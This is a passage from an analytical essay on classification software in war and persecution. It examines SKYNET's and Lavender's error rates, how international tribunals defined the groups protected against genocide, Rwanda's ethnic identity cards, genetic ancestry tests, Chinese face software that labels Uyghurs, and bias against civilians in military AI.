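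To get more examples, analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, multiplied the first rate by 55 million phones and got 99,000 false positives. They applied the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population and got about 15,000, but the NSA scanned only 55 million phones, so the figure should be about 4,400. That is still large compared with the likely number of couriers. If there were 500 couriers and the software found half of them, about 5% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers at the lower false positive rate, and about 0.25% at the higher one.

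The statistician Patrick Ball told Grothoff and Porup that the NSA's assessment would be "ridiculously optimistic" if it had tested the software on the same records that it used for training. According to the slides, the NSA did hold out each courier in turn, which partly answers this objection. His other objections are harder to answer. Seven examples are very few, and finding four of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 18% and 90%. The seven also came from one known cluster, so the held-out courier probably resembled the other six more than an unknown courier would. Ball added that the software would overlook anyone who behaved differently from the known examples, and choosing new examples by their travel patterns would make this worse. He did not object to random forests themselves, which he called a good algorithm, according to SC Magazine.

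The NSA had another reason to think the system worked. Twenty-one of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. This confirms only that the high scores picked out some people whom analysts already suspected, and it gives no information about the other 479 phones.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept reports that he had interviewed Osama bin Laden and that a slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He already had a number on an American watch list, so the label may not have come from SKYNET.

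Martin Robbins (2016), in the *Guardian*, argued that this result was a success. The software was meant to find people who carried messages to and from al-Qaeda, and a journalist who travelled to meet its leaders and received their tapes fitted that description. His argument is fair if the software is used to find leads, but using it to find targets would be disastrous, because the courier-like behaviour it correctly detected was that of a civilian.

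Robbins also found no evidence that the NSA had used SKYNET to choose people to kill. In its slides, the NSA called the results preliminary, and killing a courier would destroy the lead he provided. Grothoff and Porup concede that outsiders do not know what happened to the people SKYNET flagged. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who called whom, when and where. His remark shows that such data contributed to killings but does not connect them to SKYNET. The thousands of deaths in Grothoff and Porup's headline are therefore conjecture, although the error rates are documented.

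### Lavender

Much more testimony links the Israeli system Lavender to attacks than links SKYNET to them, but Lavender's error rate is less well documented. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a report for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the early weeks of the war.

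The Israeli military disputes this account but not the system's existence. According to Tweakers' *Israël gebruikt AI om doelen in Gaza te selecteren*, it told CNN that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a tool for identifying terrorists, and that people must verify that each target meets the legal definitions. In June 2024, it added that being in the database did not by itself make someone a lawful target, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026).

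| What is reported | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Lavender exists and combines intelligence about suspected members | The Israeli military |
| Analysts must verify each target independently | The Israeli military |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Unnamed officers |
| About 10% of its identifications were wrong | Unnamed officers, describing an internal check |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a target | An unnamed officer |
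| Shared chat groups and changes of phone or address may raise suspicion | Human Rights Watch, from military publications that may not describe Lavender's exact inputs |

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the military's statements describe the procedure while the officers describe what they did. Officers under pressure may skip independent verification that a rule requires. Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham's finding that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or check why the machine had chosen someone, and that one officer mostly made sure the target was a man. Neither the rules in force at the time nor the records of individual decisions are public.

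If the 10% figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged did not belong on the list. If Lavender scored all of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, its false alarm rate, the share of non-members it flagged, would be about 0.17%. That is almost the same as SKYNET's higher false alarm rate, at which more than 99% of the flagged phones might have belonged to people who were not couriers. The share of flags that were wrong differs so much because suspected militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

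The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. According to the report, as quoted by Longreads, Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. If the checkers tested for affiliation with Hamas, a recruiter or a tax collector would count as a correct identification, though both would be civilians under the ICRC's test. If 10% of the people on the list had no tie to an armed group and another 20% had a tie but no combat role, the list would be 90% accurate by the first standard and 70% accurate by the second.

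Checking that a target is male catches few of these mistakes. Even if half of the 3,700 had been women, removing them would only have reduced the error rate from 10% to about 5%, and any male tax collectors would have stayed on the list. Proper checks take longer. One officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 18 years at an hour each.

A mistaken identification could also lead to the deaths of many other people. According to Fortune (2024), the army tended to bomb suspects at home and reportedly accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative. If the supposed operative was himself a civilian, such an attack could kill 21 civilians.

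Arkin expected machines to protect civilians because they feel no anger, but a machine's lack of anger can also make killing easier for angry people. One officer in Abraham's report said that the officers had lost people in the attack of 7 October, and TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes him as saying, "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier". A single remark can't show how common this was, but it is a reason not to assume that an emotionless classifier makes its users calmer.

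### Scores, thresholds and unlabelled people

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss how Lavender may have produced its list of suspects. The system reportedly gave people a score from 1 to 100, and the army could adjust the threshold above which someone became a suspect. Lowering the threshold would add people to the list without any new evidence about them.

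They also discuss *positive-unlabelled learning*, a method for cases in which developers have some known members but no confirmed non-members. SKYNET's developers assumed that the randomly selected phones belonged to innocent people, whereas this method would treat the owners' status as unknown.

In one common version, the software estimates g(x), the probability that a person with features x is among the *known* fighters. If analysts have identified a fraction c of all fighters, and those they have identified are a random sample of all fighters, the probability that the person is a fighter is g(x)/c. A person with g(x) = 0.1 has a 50% chance of being a fighter if analysts know one fighter in five, and a 25% chance if they know two in five. Analysts cannot count the fighters they have not found, so c is partly a guess.

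The assumption of a random sample is doubtful too. Analysts are more likely to know about fighters who use phones carelessly or have relatives already under surveillance. The software may then learn the traits that make a person easy to notice, and give high scores to civilians who share them. War adds to this problem because people who flee from one address to another and borrow phones may produce the same pattern that Human Rights Watch found in the military publications.

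Since then, soldiers have given new accounts in the film *Naza*, and Woodcock and Rehak have concluded that Lavender violates the law of war. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The soldiers' accounts make the reports of hasty checks more credible, but they cannot provide a reliable error rate. To calculate one, independent investigators would need a random sample of the 37,000 names and enough evidence about each person sampled to establish what, if anything, he had done for the group.

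## Belief, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

Whether a man has enlisted is a matter of fact, even when no outsider can find it out. With ethnicity, people often disagree about which fact would settle the question. It might be his parents' group, his language, the entry on his identity card, what he calls himself or what his neighbours call him, and these can conflict. The same answer can be correct under one rule and wrong under another, so a membership function for ethnicity needs the rule as a second input. It becomes f(x, r) instead of f(x), where r is a rule such as "he belongs to his father's group" or "he belongs to the group he names when asked".

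Under the law of war, faith or descent never makes a person a lawful target, so an attacker has no lawful use for a system that classifies people by either. Courts have still needed a way to classify people like this, because genocide is a crime against particular kinds of group. Police forces have also ordered software that labels faces by ethnicity.

### The four groups in the Genocide Convention

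The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing members of a group, or committing certain other acts against them, with intent to destroy all or part of "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". It does not define the four kinds of group. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which the United Nations set up after the 1994 genocide, defined them in *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu* (1998), the trial of a local mayor.

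| Group | The tribunal's definition | What an outsider might go by |
|---|---|---|
| National | People perceived to share a legal bond of citizenship, with mutual rights and duties | Passports and civil registers |
| Ethnic | People who share a language or culture | Speech, names, customs |
| Racial | People with hereditary physical traits, often identified with a region | Appearance |
| Religious | People who share a religion, denomination or mode of worship | Public worship, religious registers |

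A strict definition of an ethnic group would have excluded the victims, because the Tutsi had the same language and culture as other Rwandans. In extracts reproduced by Case Matrix Network, an online collection of material from international judgments, the judges answered this by pointing to identity cards recording every citizen as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, laws requiring the same entry on birth certificates, and a custom by which children took their father's group. Witnesses had named their own ethnic group in court and generally knew that of their friends and neighbours. The killers had also thought of the Tutsi as an ethnic group.

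The judges also concluded from the drafting history that the Convention protects any "stable and permanent" group whose members normally belong to it by birth. This description fits the Tutsi reasonably well, but religious and national groups less so, because people can convert or change citizenship.

### How the tribunals decided who belonged

Later judges gave more weight to perception. In its 1999 judgment against Georges Rutaganda, a militia leader, the ICTR found no generally accepted definition of any of the four groups. It called membership "in essence, a subjective rather than an objective concept", because the killer perceives the victim as belonging to a group he means to destroy. But the judges added that a subjective definition was not enough by itself, and that they would decide each case on the evidence and the political and cultural context.

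Eight days later the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, ruled on Goran Jelisić, who had murdered detainees at a camp in Bosnia. Its judges thought a religious group could still be identified objectively. But they called defining a national, ethnic or racial group by scientific criteria "a perilous exercise", whose result might not match how the people concerned saw themselves. They asked instead whom the perpetrators had stigmatised as a separate group. They would also protect a group defined by exclusion, as everyone the perpetrators did not count as their own. The tribunal still acquitted Jelisić of genocide, because the prosecution had not proved that he intended to destroy the Muslims as a group.

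The idea that a group could be defined by exclusion lasted until 2006, when the ICTY appeal judges rejected it in the case of Milomir Stakić. Stakić had led the municipality of Prijedor while Serb forces killed and expelled its Muslims and Croats, and the prosecution wanted to treat the victims as a single group of "non-Serbs". The judges reasoned that the words "as such" in the definition of genocide require an intent to destroy a group with an identity of its own, and that people who merely lack a Serb identity do not form one. The court therefore had to consider genocide against Bosnian Muslims and against Bosnian Croats separately. The judges also held that stigmatisation by the perpetrators can be one criterion of a group but not the only one. In a partial dissent, Judge Shahabuddeen agreed that the perpetrator's view cannot suffice alone, but argued that "as such" does not settle what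 makes a group.

The law of war, by contrast, defines civilians negatively, by what they are not. "Non-Serb" is also a negative definition, so the judges' reason for rejecting it must come from the nature of the crime of genocide.

A perpetrator's perception can also affect whether an individual counts as a member of the targeted group. IRMCT's *Targeted / protected group*, a digest from the body that took over the two tribunals' work, includes a 2007 appeal ruling that the killing of Hutu political opponents was not genocide, because the killers knew them to be Hutu. The appeal judges accepted that courts may in some circumstances consider how the perpetrators perceived a victim. A person of Hutu descent whom a militiaman mistook for a Tutsi might then count as a member of the targeted group.

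These tests serve to judge perpetrators after the event, and they make poor specifications for a machine. One of their inputs is the persecutor's rule, which a machine could reproduce only by classifying people as their persecutors do. Another is official classification, which a government can change. If a state used software to label its citizens, the labels might in time become evidence that the group exists, as the Rwandan identity cards did. Comparing the software with those labels would then not be an independent check.

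### Rwanda's identity cards

According to *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace* (Piton, 2019), Belgian officials in the 1920s considered making Rwandans wear metal identification bracelets to give the administration better control over policing and taxes. They chose booklets instead, which from the 1930s recorded each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, along with many other details. The booklet called this category a "tribe" in 1930 and a "race" in 1944. The Kinyarwanda word *ubwoko* still meant the holder's clan on the 1944 booklet, but it meant the holder's ethnic group on the cards that the Akayesu judges examined.

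After independence, governments kept the ethnic entry, now on identity cards, and used it to control the Tutsi, who were subject to quotas. Officials worried constantly that Tutsi were passing as Hutu. Some Tutsi forged or altered their papers, though Piton says the scale is still unknown.

Jovithe Ryaka, a survivor who testified in Paris in 2018, had lost his papers before the genocide. A clerk he played football with issued him a new card that described him as Hutu, and told him it would be useful one day. When Ryaka took the card to the mayor, Octavien Ngenzi, to be signed, Ngenzi fined the clerk 500 francs and made out another card with the word "Tutsi".

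Piton also retells the story of Claudette, which Timothy Longman first published in 2001. Her identity card listed her as Hutu, which had allowed her to attend secondary school, and she had faced little discrimination until April 1994. Then a rumour spread that her family was not really Hutu. Local people sent a delegation to her father's home region and learned that her grandfather had been known there as a Tutsi before he moved. Her grandfather and father were murdered, while Claudette survived in a convent.

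Claudette's card and her family's past in another district indicated different ethnicities, and no further information about her could have shown which was correct. The killers chose a rule to settle the question. They also reversed the law of war's presumption that people are protected when their status is in doubt. The radio stations that encouraged the genocide told people to check papers strictly and warned that they might be false. A card marked Tutsi could condemn its holder, but one marked Hutu did not reliably save him, because people who distrusted a card turned to physical stereotypes and to what neighbours knew.

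The cards probably had the greatest effect among strangers, since neighbours already knew, or thought they knew, each other's ethnicity. At a roadblock, a militiaman could read one word on a card and act within seconds, knowing nothing else about the traveller. A peace agreement of August 1993 had provided for removing ethnicity from official documents, and the president had announced the change, but the authorities never carried it out. Between 800,000 and a million people died in about three months.

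### Belief

Other people can only infer what a person believes from what he says and does, so whether a membership function for religion could be correct depends partly on how a religious group is defined. The Akayesu definition includes "mode of worship", which others can observe. According to Case Matrix Network, the judges in another Rwandan case, against Kayishema and Ruzindana, also included groups "sharing common beliefs". A man who lost his faith years ago but goes to the mosque every Friday to please his mother is a member by worship but not by belief. His religion may also have its own rule, based on a ceremony or a parent's faith, that counts him as a member whatever he believes.

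The usual signs of belief can all have other explanations. A woman may cover her hair because of faith, local custom, a law or the dust, and many believers wear nothing distinctive. People also go to places of worship for funerals, food and shelter. Speech is equally unreliable in a war, because villagers under an armed group's control have good reason to praise it and may denounce it once the army arrives. A model trained on what they post or say could mainly predict who controls the village.

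Even perfect knowledge of people's beliefs would not identify lawful targets. Suppose that 3,000 of a district's 10,000 adults want the rebels to win. These sympathisers include 180 of the rebels' 200 fighters, and the other 20 fighters were forced to join and do not share the cause. A system that detected belief perfectly and flagged every sympathiser would flag 3,000 people, of whom 180 (6%) were fighters, and would miss the 20 conscripts. Better sensing would not correct these errors, because they come from using belief as the criterion.

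On the Red Cross's reading, a man who prays for the rebels, argues for them in the market or votes for their political wing remains a civilian, because he has no combat role and has committed no hostile act. Even the oath of loyalty on the American list of indicators is evidence of a tie to the organisation, not just of agreement with its aims. Conversely, an enlisted soldier who detests his own government is still a lawful target. Army chaplains are protected because of the job they hold, so an equally devout rifleman has no such protection.

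Speech can affect how a person is classified when it is itself an act. A preacher who passes on the order for an ambush is helping to carry it out, but one who only preaches that the rebels' cause is holy remains a civilian, as do listeners who agree with him.

### What an ancestry test estimates

A person's *genetic ancestry* covers only those ancestors whose DNA he carries, so genetic data may not offer the objective criterion that the judges in the Jelisić case could not find. *Power and Limitations of Inferring Genetic Ancestry* (Bird, King and Hellenthal, 2025) explains that many ancestors leave no DNA in a given descendant. Ten generations ago, or roughly 250 to 300 years, a person had up to 2^10 = 1,024 ancestors, each of whom contributed less than a thousandth of his genome on average. For any one of them, there is about a 58% chance that no detectable relationship remains. At fourteen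 generations, the chance is over 95%.

Each chromosome combines pieces from many ancestors, because chromosomes are reshuffled in every generation. Most ancestry tests compare the customer's chromosomes, piece by piece, with a *reference panel*, a set of people whose origins the developers presume to know. Software finds the closest match for each piece and adds up the matches. A result of "40% Welsh" means that about 40% of the genome most closely resembles the people whom the testing company has labelled Welsh.

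DNA contains no place names or ethnic terms, so developers usually take the labels from what the people in the panel reported about their birthplace or ethnicity. The test therefore still relies on self-description. The choice of panel can also mislead. Bird and colleagues note that if the only British people in it came from one small part of Wales, a customer with recent British ancestry might match the French samples better. One participant in *Genetic ancestry and the colonial legacies of race in genomics*, a 2025 discussion among researchers, reports that an expert committee preferred the term "genetic similarity" for this reason.

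With good panels, the results can be fine-grained. Bird and colleagues cite work that can fairly reliably distinguish people from different English counties, and from ethnic groups in Cameroon living less than 20 kilometres apart. They attribute this to people tending to have children with those who live nearby. So ancestry and ethnicity can be closely correlated in a particular place, but this does not show that one determines the other.

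### How much people differ within and between groups

In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin measured how much human genetic variation lies within groups and how much lies between them. He used Shannon's measure of information, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the frequency of each form of a gene. If a gene has two forms that are equally common overall, H is 1 bit. Suppose one form has a frequency of 60% in one group and 40% in another group of the same size. H within each group is then about 0.97 bits, so about 97% of the variation lies within the groups, and knowing someone's group removes only about 3% of the uncertainty about which form they carry.

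Lewontin averaged such figures over the genes for which he had data. Novembre (2022) reviews the result in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*. *Empirical Distributions of F ST from Large-Scale Human Polymorphism Data*, published after Lewontin's analysis, used a different measure and a much larger catalogue of genetic variants from eight populations, and found a similar split.

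| Share of genetic variation | Lewontin's data | Later catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Within populations | 85.4% | about 87% |
| Between populations of the same race or continent | 8.3% | 1% |
| Between races or continents | 6.3% | 12% |

The statistician A. W. F. Edwards later objected, correctly, that individuals can still be sorted by ancestry despite these figures. The figures are averages over single genes, while ancestry tests combine a great many. Each gene is weak evidence of ancestry, but many together can be strong evidence. *Population structure and pharmacogenomic risk stratification in the United States* reconciles the two findings in the same way. Novembre argues that Edwards was answering a different question from Lewontin. Lewontin had asked whether a racial label predicts much about a typical gene, and it does not.

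How well genetic ancestry matches the labels people use for themselves depends heavily on the test. *Integrating genetic ancestry into clinical care* (2026) compared patients' race or ethnicity in a Californian university's health records with four sets of ancestry estimates, two from commercial companies and two calculated from public databases. The share of samples that agreed with the record at a level of at least 90% was only 2.57% for one company and 80.05% for the other, and 87.98% and 89.34% for the two calculations from public databases.

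Even a perfect test of genetic ancestry would not settle a person's ethnicity. By Rwandan custom, ethnicity followed the father's line, so a child of a Tutsi father and a Hutu mother counted as Tutsi, and a child of a Hutu father and a Tutsi mother counted as Hutu. A test that measured how much ancestry each child had from each group would give the same result for both, because each has half from either side. Bird and colleagues describe ethnicity as fluid, based on how people claim identity with a group through culture, language, religion or history, and say it can change within a lifetime. A person's genome does not change when they convert, marry into another community or join an army, and two brothers with almost the same ancestry can fight on opposite sides.

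### Software that labels faces by ethnicity

Several Chinese companies have developed software that sorts faces by ethnic group and in particular picks out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-western China whom the authorities have detained in large numbers. Much of the evidence comes from IPVM, an American research firm that reviews surveillance technology, and consists of the companies' own documents.

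In November 2019 IPVM reported that Hikvision, a camera maker, had advertised a camera on its website that could recognise a person's sex, ethnicity ("such as Uyghur, Han") and skin colour with at least 90% accuracy. According to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, the company later told the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that it had removed the function, but declined to clarify the status of its Uyghur recognition. In July 2022 it said again that it had stopped. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a $6 million contract from December 2022 in which a county on the southern island of Hainan specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection.

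The telecommunications company Huawei tested face-recognition software from another firm, Megvii, on its own hardware. The test report was marked confidential, but someone uploaded it to Huawei's website, where IPVM found it through a Google search. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* shows that a "Uyghur alert" was among the basic functions that the software "passed". Huawei told the *Washington Post* that the document was genuine but "simply a test" that never led to a real-world application, BioEdge reports. Huawei, Megvii and SenseTime also filed patent documents describing ways to detect ethnicity, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed*, and Huawei asked the Chinese patent office for permission to delete its references to Uyghurs.

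The camera maker Dahua denied selling any product with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". But it had published code on the software site GitHub that pointed to one, and it deleted the code after an engineer drew attention to it, ID Tech Wire reports. IPVM and the *Los Angeles Times* then found documents describing "real-time Uyghur Warnings" for police, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*.

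The Next Web (2021) cites 12 government projects across China that required Uyghur analytics. In evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) said such requirements were common even outside Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. The requirements for one project in Gansu province included automatically labelling faces by age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)".

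These documents show that companies developed the function and that officials wanted it. A "pass" in a test report or a line in a tender is much weaker evidence of how well the software works or how widely police use it. Hikvision's 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct answer. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so developers may have used official records as the correct answers. If so, the software learned to predict a person's officially recorded ethnicity from their face.

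In a city where one resident in a thousand is Uyghur, a camera that correctly classified 90% of Uyghurs and 90% of everyone else would still be wrong in about 99% of its alerts. It could do harm despite these errors, because it would flag nine in ten Uyghurs and police could use identity cards to separate them from the people flagged by mistake. A more accurate camera would help the police do this and leave Uyghurs worse off. Greater accuracy protects people when a weapon must spare civilians, but the objection here is to the purpose of the classification.

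### Collecting labels in order to protect people

A minority can prove that a police system flags its members too often only if someone has recorded who those members are. Suppose a system wrongly flags 2% of the population, and the minority makes up a tenth of that population. The system could be wrongly flagging 11% of the minority and 1% of everyone else. Deleting the ethnic labels would make this difference impossible to find without removing it.

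Courts can need the labels too. The identity cards that exposed the Tutsi later helped to convince the Akayesu judges that the Tutsi were a distinct group. At the Paris trial in 2018, another survivor, Eulade Rwigema, took out the laminated card he had carried in 1994. He wanted to show that the defendant, Ngenzi, who had signed it as mayor, could not deny knowing him. Rwigema said he had been persecuted because of this card. Doctors can also use the labels, because some genetic variants that affect how people respond to drugs are more common in some groups than in others.

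Opponents of collecting labels reply that records last longer than the purpose they were made for. The Belgian booklets were for policing and taxation, the independent state used the same entry for quotas, and the killers of 1994 used it to choose victims. A benign stated purpose offers little protection, because no government can bind its successors and because extremist newspapers in Rwanda also defended the entry in the name of "security" and "democracy". Records also force people like Claudette into a single category.

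A card that left ethnicity blank would have made it harder for the Rwandan killers to sort strangers at a roadblock, and Ryaka's friend evidently thought that one word on a card might make a difference. Supporters of the cards can fairly answer that the killers also used neighbours' knowledge and people's looks. That counts against the claim that blank cards would have prevented the genocide, but it is less persuasive as a defence of recording ethnicity.

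The conflict is less severe for audits than it first appears, because an auditor needs only a sample, not the full register a persecutor would want. Estimating an error rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample of about 1.96²p(1 − p)/e² people. For an error rate of around 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 1,800 members of the group. They could be volunteers who describe their own ethnicity. An independent body could hold their answers, publish only the error rates and then delete the answers.

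This compromise has weaknesses. Volunteers are not a random sample, and the people with the most to fear are the least likely to volunteer. A small community may have fewer than 1,800 members. The data are also dangerous if they include photographs, because a developer could use a few thousand faces with ethnic labels to train an ethnicity detector. An auditor can reduce that risk by running the test where the photographs are stored and exporting only the counts.

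A guard can often protect a group from violence without knowing who belongs to it, by watching for the attackers. An observer who sees militiamen stopping cars and reading identity cards can raise the alarm without knowing which passengers are Tutsi. Slower forms of persecution, such as a school quota or a police force that stops one minority more than others, can't be seen in a single event, so finding them still requires counting people by group.

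## Unequal errors by sex, age, skin colour and disability

Targeting software could make most of its mistakes about one group even if an army removed every reference to sex, age, ethnicity and disability from it. Suppose a district contains 9,000 settled civilians and 1,000 migrant workers, who are also civilians. The software has no data on who is a migrant, but it flags anyone who uses prepaid phone cards and often travels at night. If 2% of the settled civilians and 20% of the migrant workers do both, it flags 180 settled civilians and 200 migrant workers. Migrant workers are a tenth of the civilians but account for more than half of the false alarms.

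Lawyers call it *indirect discrimination* when a uniform rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Anti-discrimination law has long recognised the concept, but it is unsettled whether the law of war forbids such discrimination when an army chooses its targets.

### Mistaken for threats, or not detected

Laura Bruun and Marta Bo examined the problem in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025. They drew on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where experts from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the ICRC discussed hypothetical cases. The study therefore explains how bias could cause harm, but doesn't measure how often it does.

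They use "bias" to mean an unintended, "systemic and unfair" tendency for or against a group. This bias can lead software to mistake civilians for threats or fail to detect them.

When software mistakes people for threats, the cause is often a proxy that developers have carried over from one population to another. Bruun and Bo give the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where many migrant workers use them. Software that treats groups of armed men as fighters could also flag a hunting party or a celebration where people fire into the air.

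A disabled person's behaviour can also look hostile. In a 2024 discussion of George Dvaladze's *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict*, Alexander Breitegger, a legal adviser at the ICRC, described a deaf person who ignores a shouted order, a blind person whose cane looks like a weapon as they unfold it, and a person with an intellectual disability who runs excitedly towards the fighting.

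Civilians go undetected when the data contain too few people like them, as can happen to wheelchair users. SIPRI also gives the example of software that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present. If ten of a building's forty residents have no phone, a commander who relies on the estimate will weigh thirty lives instead of forty against the value of the target.

A weapon that fails to detect a wheelchair user will not select her as a target, but it may attack something beside her. This matters most in areas that civilians are supposed to have left. Breitegger notes that disabled people are more likely to stay behind, because warnings, shelters and transport are often inaccessible to them. Suppose a town has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 16% are disabled, and an evacuation moves 90% of the disabled inhabitants and 99% of the others. About two-thirds of the people who remain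 (160 of 244) would be disabled. A detector tested on the town's ordinary population would then be used on one with a much higher proportion of disabled people.

Data can also go out of date as a war continues. SIPRI cites estimates that disabled people make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% in a conflict. Software that adapts to its users' choices can pick up their prejudices, even if its original data were balanced.

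### Does the ban on adverse distinction cover targeting?

The ban on adverse distinction, or unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race or sex, still permits some unequal treatment, since an army may attack soldiers and not civilians. SIPRI, drawing on Dvaladze's work, sets out four conditions for an unlawful distinction:

- it treats someone unfavourably;
- other people in a relevantly similar situation fare better;
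- the difference rests on an identifiable characteristic, such as sex, race or age;
- the difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

The rule can also cover indirect discrimination. A camp that serves every prisoner the same meal may discriminate against those whose religion forbids them to eat it. Dvaladze argues that discrimination doesn't require intent, so a developer could not defend a disparity by saying it was unintended.

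These examples concern people whom a party to the conflict already holds. It is much less clear whether the rule also applies to choosing targets. The ICRC's online casebook describes a ban on adverse distinction in the "treatment of persons". The ICRC's study of customary law puts the rule in its *Fundamental Guarantees* chapter, which covers civilians in a party's power and people who are out of the fight. The part of Additional Protocol I on methods of warfare does not mention adverse distinction.

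Dvaladze nevertheless argues that the rule applies to planning and carrying out attacks. Mona Rishmawi, a former UN human rights official, and the organisation Article 36 share this view. Breitegger is more cautious and says the question is "subject to ongoing examination". He points out that proving discrimination would require comparing similar attacks in similar situations, including the military advantage each offered, and that outsiders rarely have this information.

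Software could make such comparisons easier, because an investigator could run the same program on thousands of recordings of civilians from different groups and count its mistakes for each group. But the army would have to hand over the program, and few armies would do so willingly.

Some people doubt that a separate rule on discrimination would add much, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians of every group. The legal scholar Peter Westen called equality an "empty idea" for a similar reason. Vanessa Murphy, another ICRC legal adviser, replies that non-discrimination rules cover conduct that other rules do not. In targeting, this could include honest mistakes. A commander who took every feasible precaution may have acted lawfully even if the attack killed a migrant worker. If such mistakes happen ten times as often to migrant workers as to their neighbours, examining one attack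 at a time will not reveal the difference. A ban on adverse distinction would make the pattern itself a legal issue.

But equal error rates alone are a poor standard for a weapon. An army could remove the disparity in the phone example by flagging 20% of the settled civilians as well, which would produce 1,620 more false alarms.

SIPRI's most practical argument, which does not depend on settling this dispute, is that negligence is enough to breach an attacker's duties to take constant care and verify targets. An army that knows its software often mistakes migrant workers for fighters, and could reduce the problem but does not, is therefore probably already breaking the law. A legal duty to make error rates equal across groups is much harder to find.

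### Men of military age

Treating men as suspects because of their sex and age is direct discrimination, not an unintended effect of the data. Examples include the American practice of counting men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, and the reported check on Lavender's recommendations, in which an officer mainly confirmed that the target was male. Acheson (2025) says in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* that categorising all men as militants is gender-based violence.

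In nearly every war most fighters are men, but most men may still be civilians. Suppose a town has 10,000 inhabitants, including 2,500 men aged 18 to 45. It has 250 fighters, and 240 of them (96%) are men in that age range. A man of that age is about 72 times as likely to be a fighter as anyone else in the town, yet 2,260 of the 2,500 men, or more than 90%, are civilians.

Being a man aged 18 to 45 is a weak proxy for being a fighter because many civilians are also men of that age. This group makes up 96% of the fighters and about 23% of the civilians, so learning that someone belongs to it multiplies the odds that he is a fighter by 0.96/0.23, or about four. Even if every fighter belonged to it, the multiplier would be only 1/0.23, or a little over four.

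Software could instead use sex and age as one input among many, which is easier to defend. Suppose a camera records an act that is 100 times as common among fighters as among civilians. If the person is a man of military age, the probability that he is a fighter rises from about 10% to 91%. For anyone else in the town, it rises from 0.1% to 12%. With a cut-off of 90%, the software would mark the man for attack but not a woman who had done the same thing.

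If the figures are right, the 91% is accurate, and ignoring sex would discard real information. But the software then needs less evidence to classify the man as a fighter because of what other men have chosen to do. Article 36 argues that distinctions based on traits people cannot easily change, such as sex, are especially hard to justify, unlike those based on insignia. The calculation also assumes that the act is equally strong evidence for both sexes. If civilian men carry rifles more often than civilian women do, a rifle is weaker evidence against a man, and software that does not account for this will overstate the probability that he is a fighter.

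Rishmawi agrees with Dvaladze that targeting people because of prejudice, without verified information about their status, role or conduct, violates the rules on distinction and precautions as well as the ban on adverse distinction. SIPRI reports some disagreement about how far the law restricts the use of identity markers, because the law gives armies broad discretion in designing target profiles. SIPRI itself thinks stereotypes are unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

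SIPRI sets aside the opposite mistake, in which software trained on male soldiers misses female fighters, because it sees no humanitarian risk in that. But the mistake may put civilian women at risk. An armed group that knew the software missed women would have a reason to send women on attacks, and the army might then start to suspect all women.

### Measured gaps in person and face recognition

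*Person detection* determines whether a person is present, and its errors can leave civilians out of a commander's estimate. *Face recognition* compares a face with stored pictures to identify the person, and its errors can match an innocent passer-by to someone on a target list.

In an early audit, published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, but about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Those programs are now obsolete, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

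Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, published in *Nature* in November 2025, tests programs that detect people and faces. *FHIBE*, a summary of the project, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and people with lighter skin, but the results varied by model and task. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reviews earlier work on face detection and finds that darker-skinned people were consistently at a disadvantage. One study found that programs detected women's faces better than men's, and another found the reverse.

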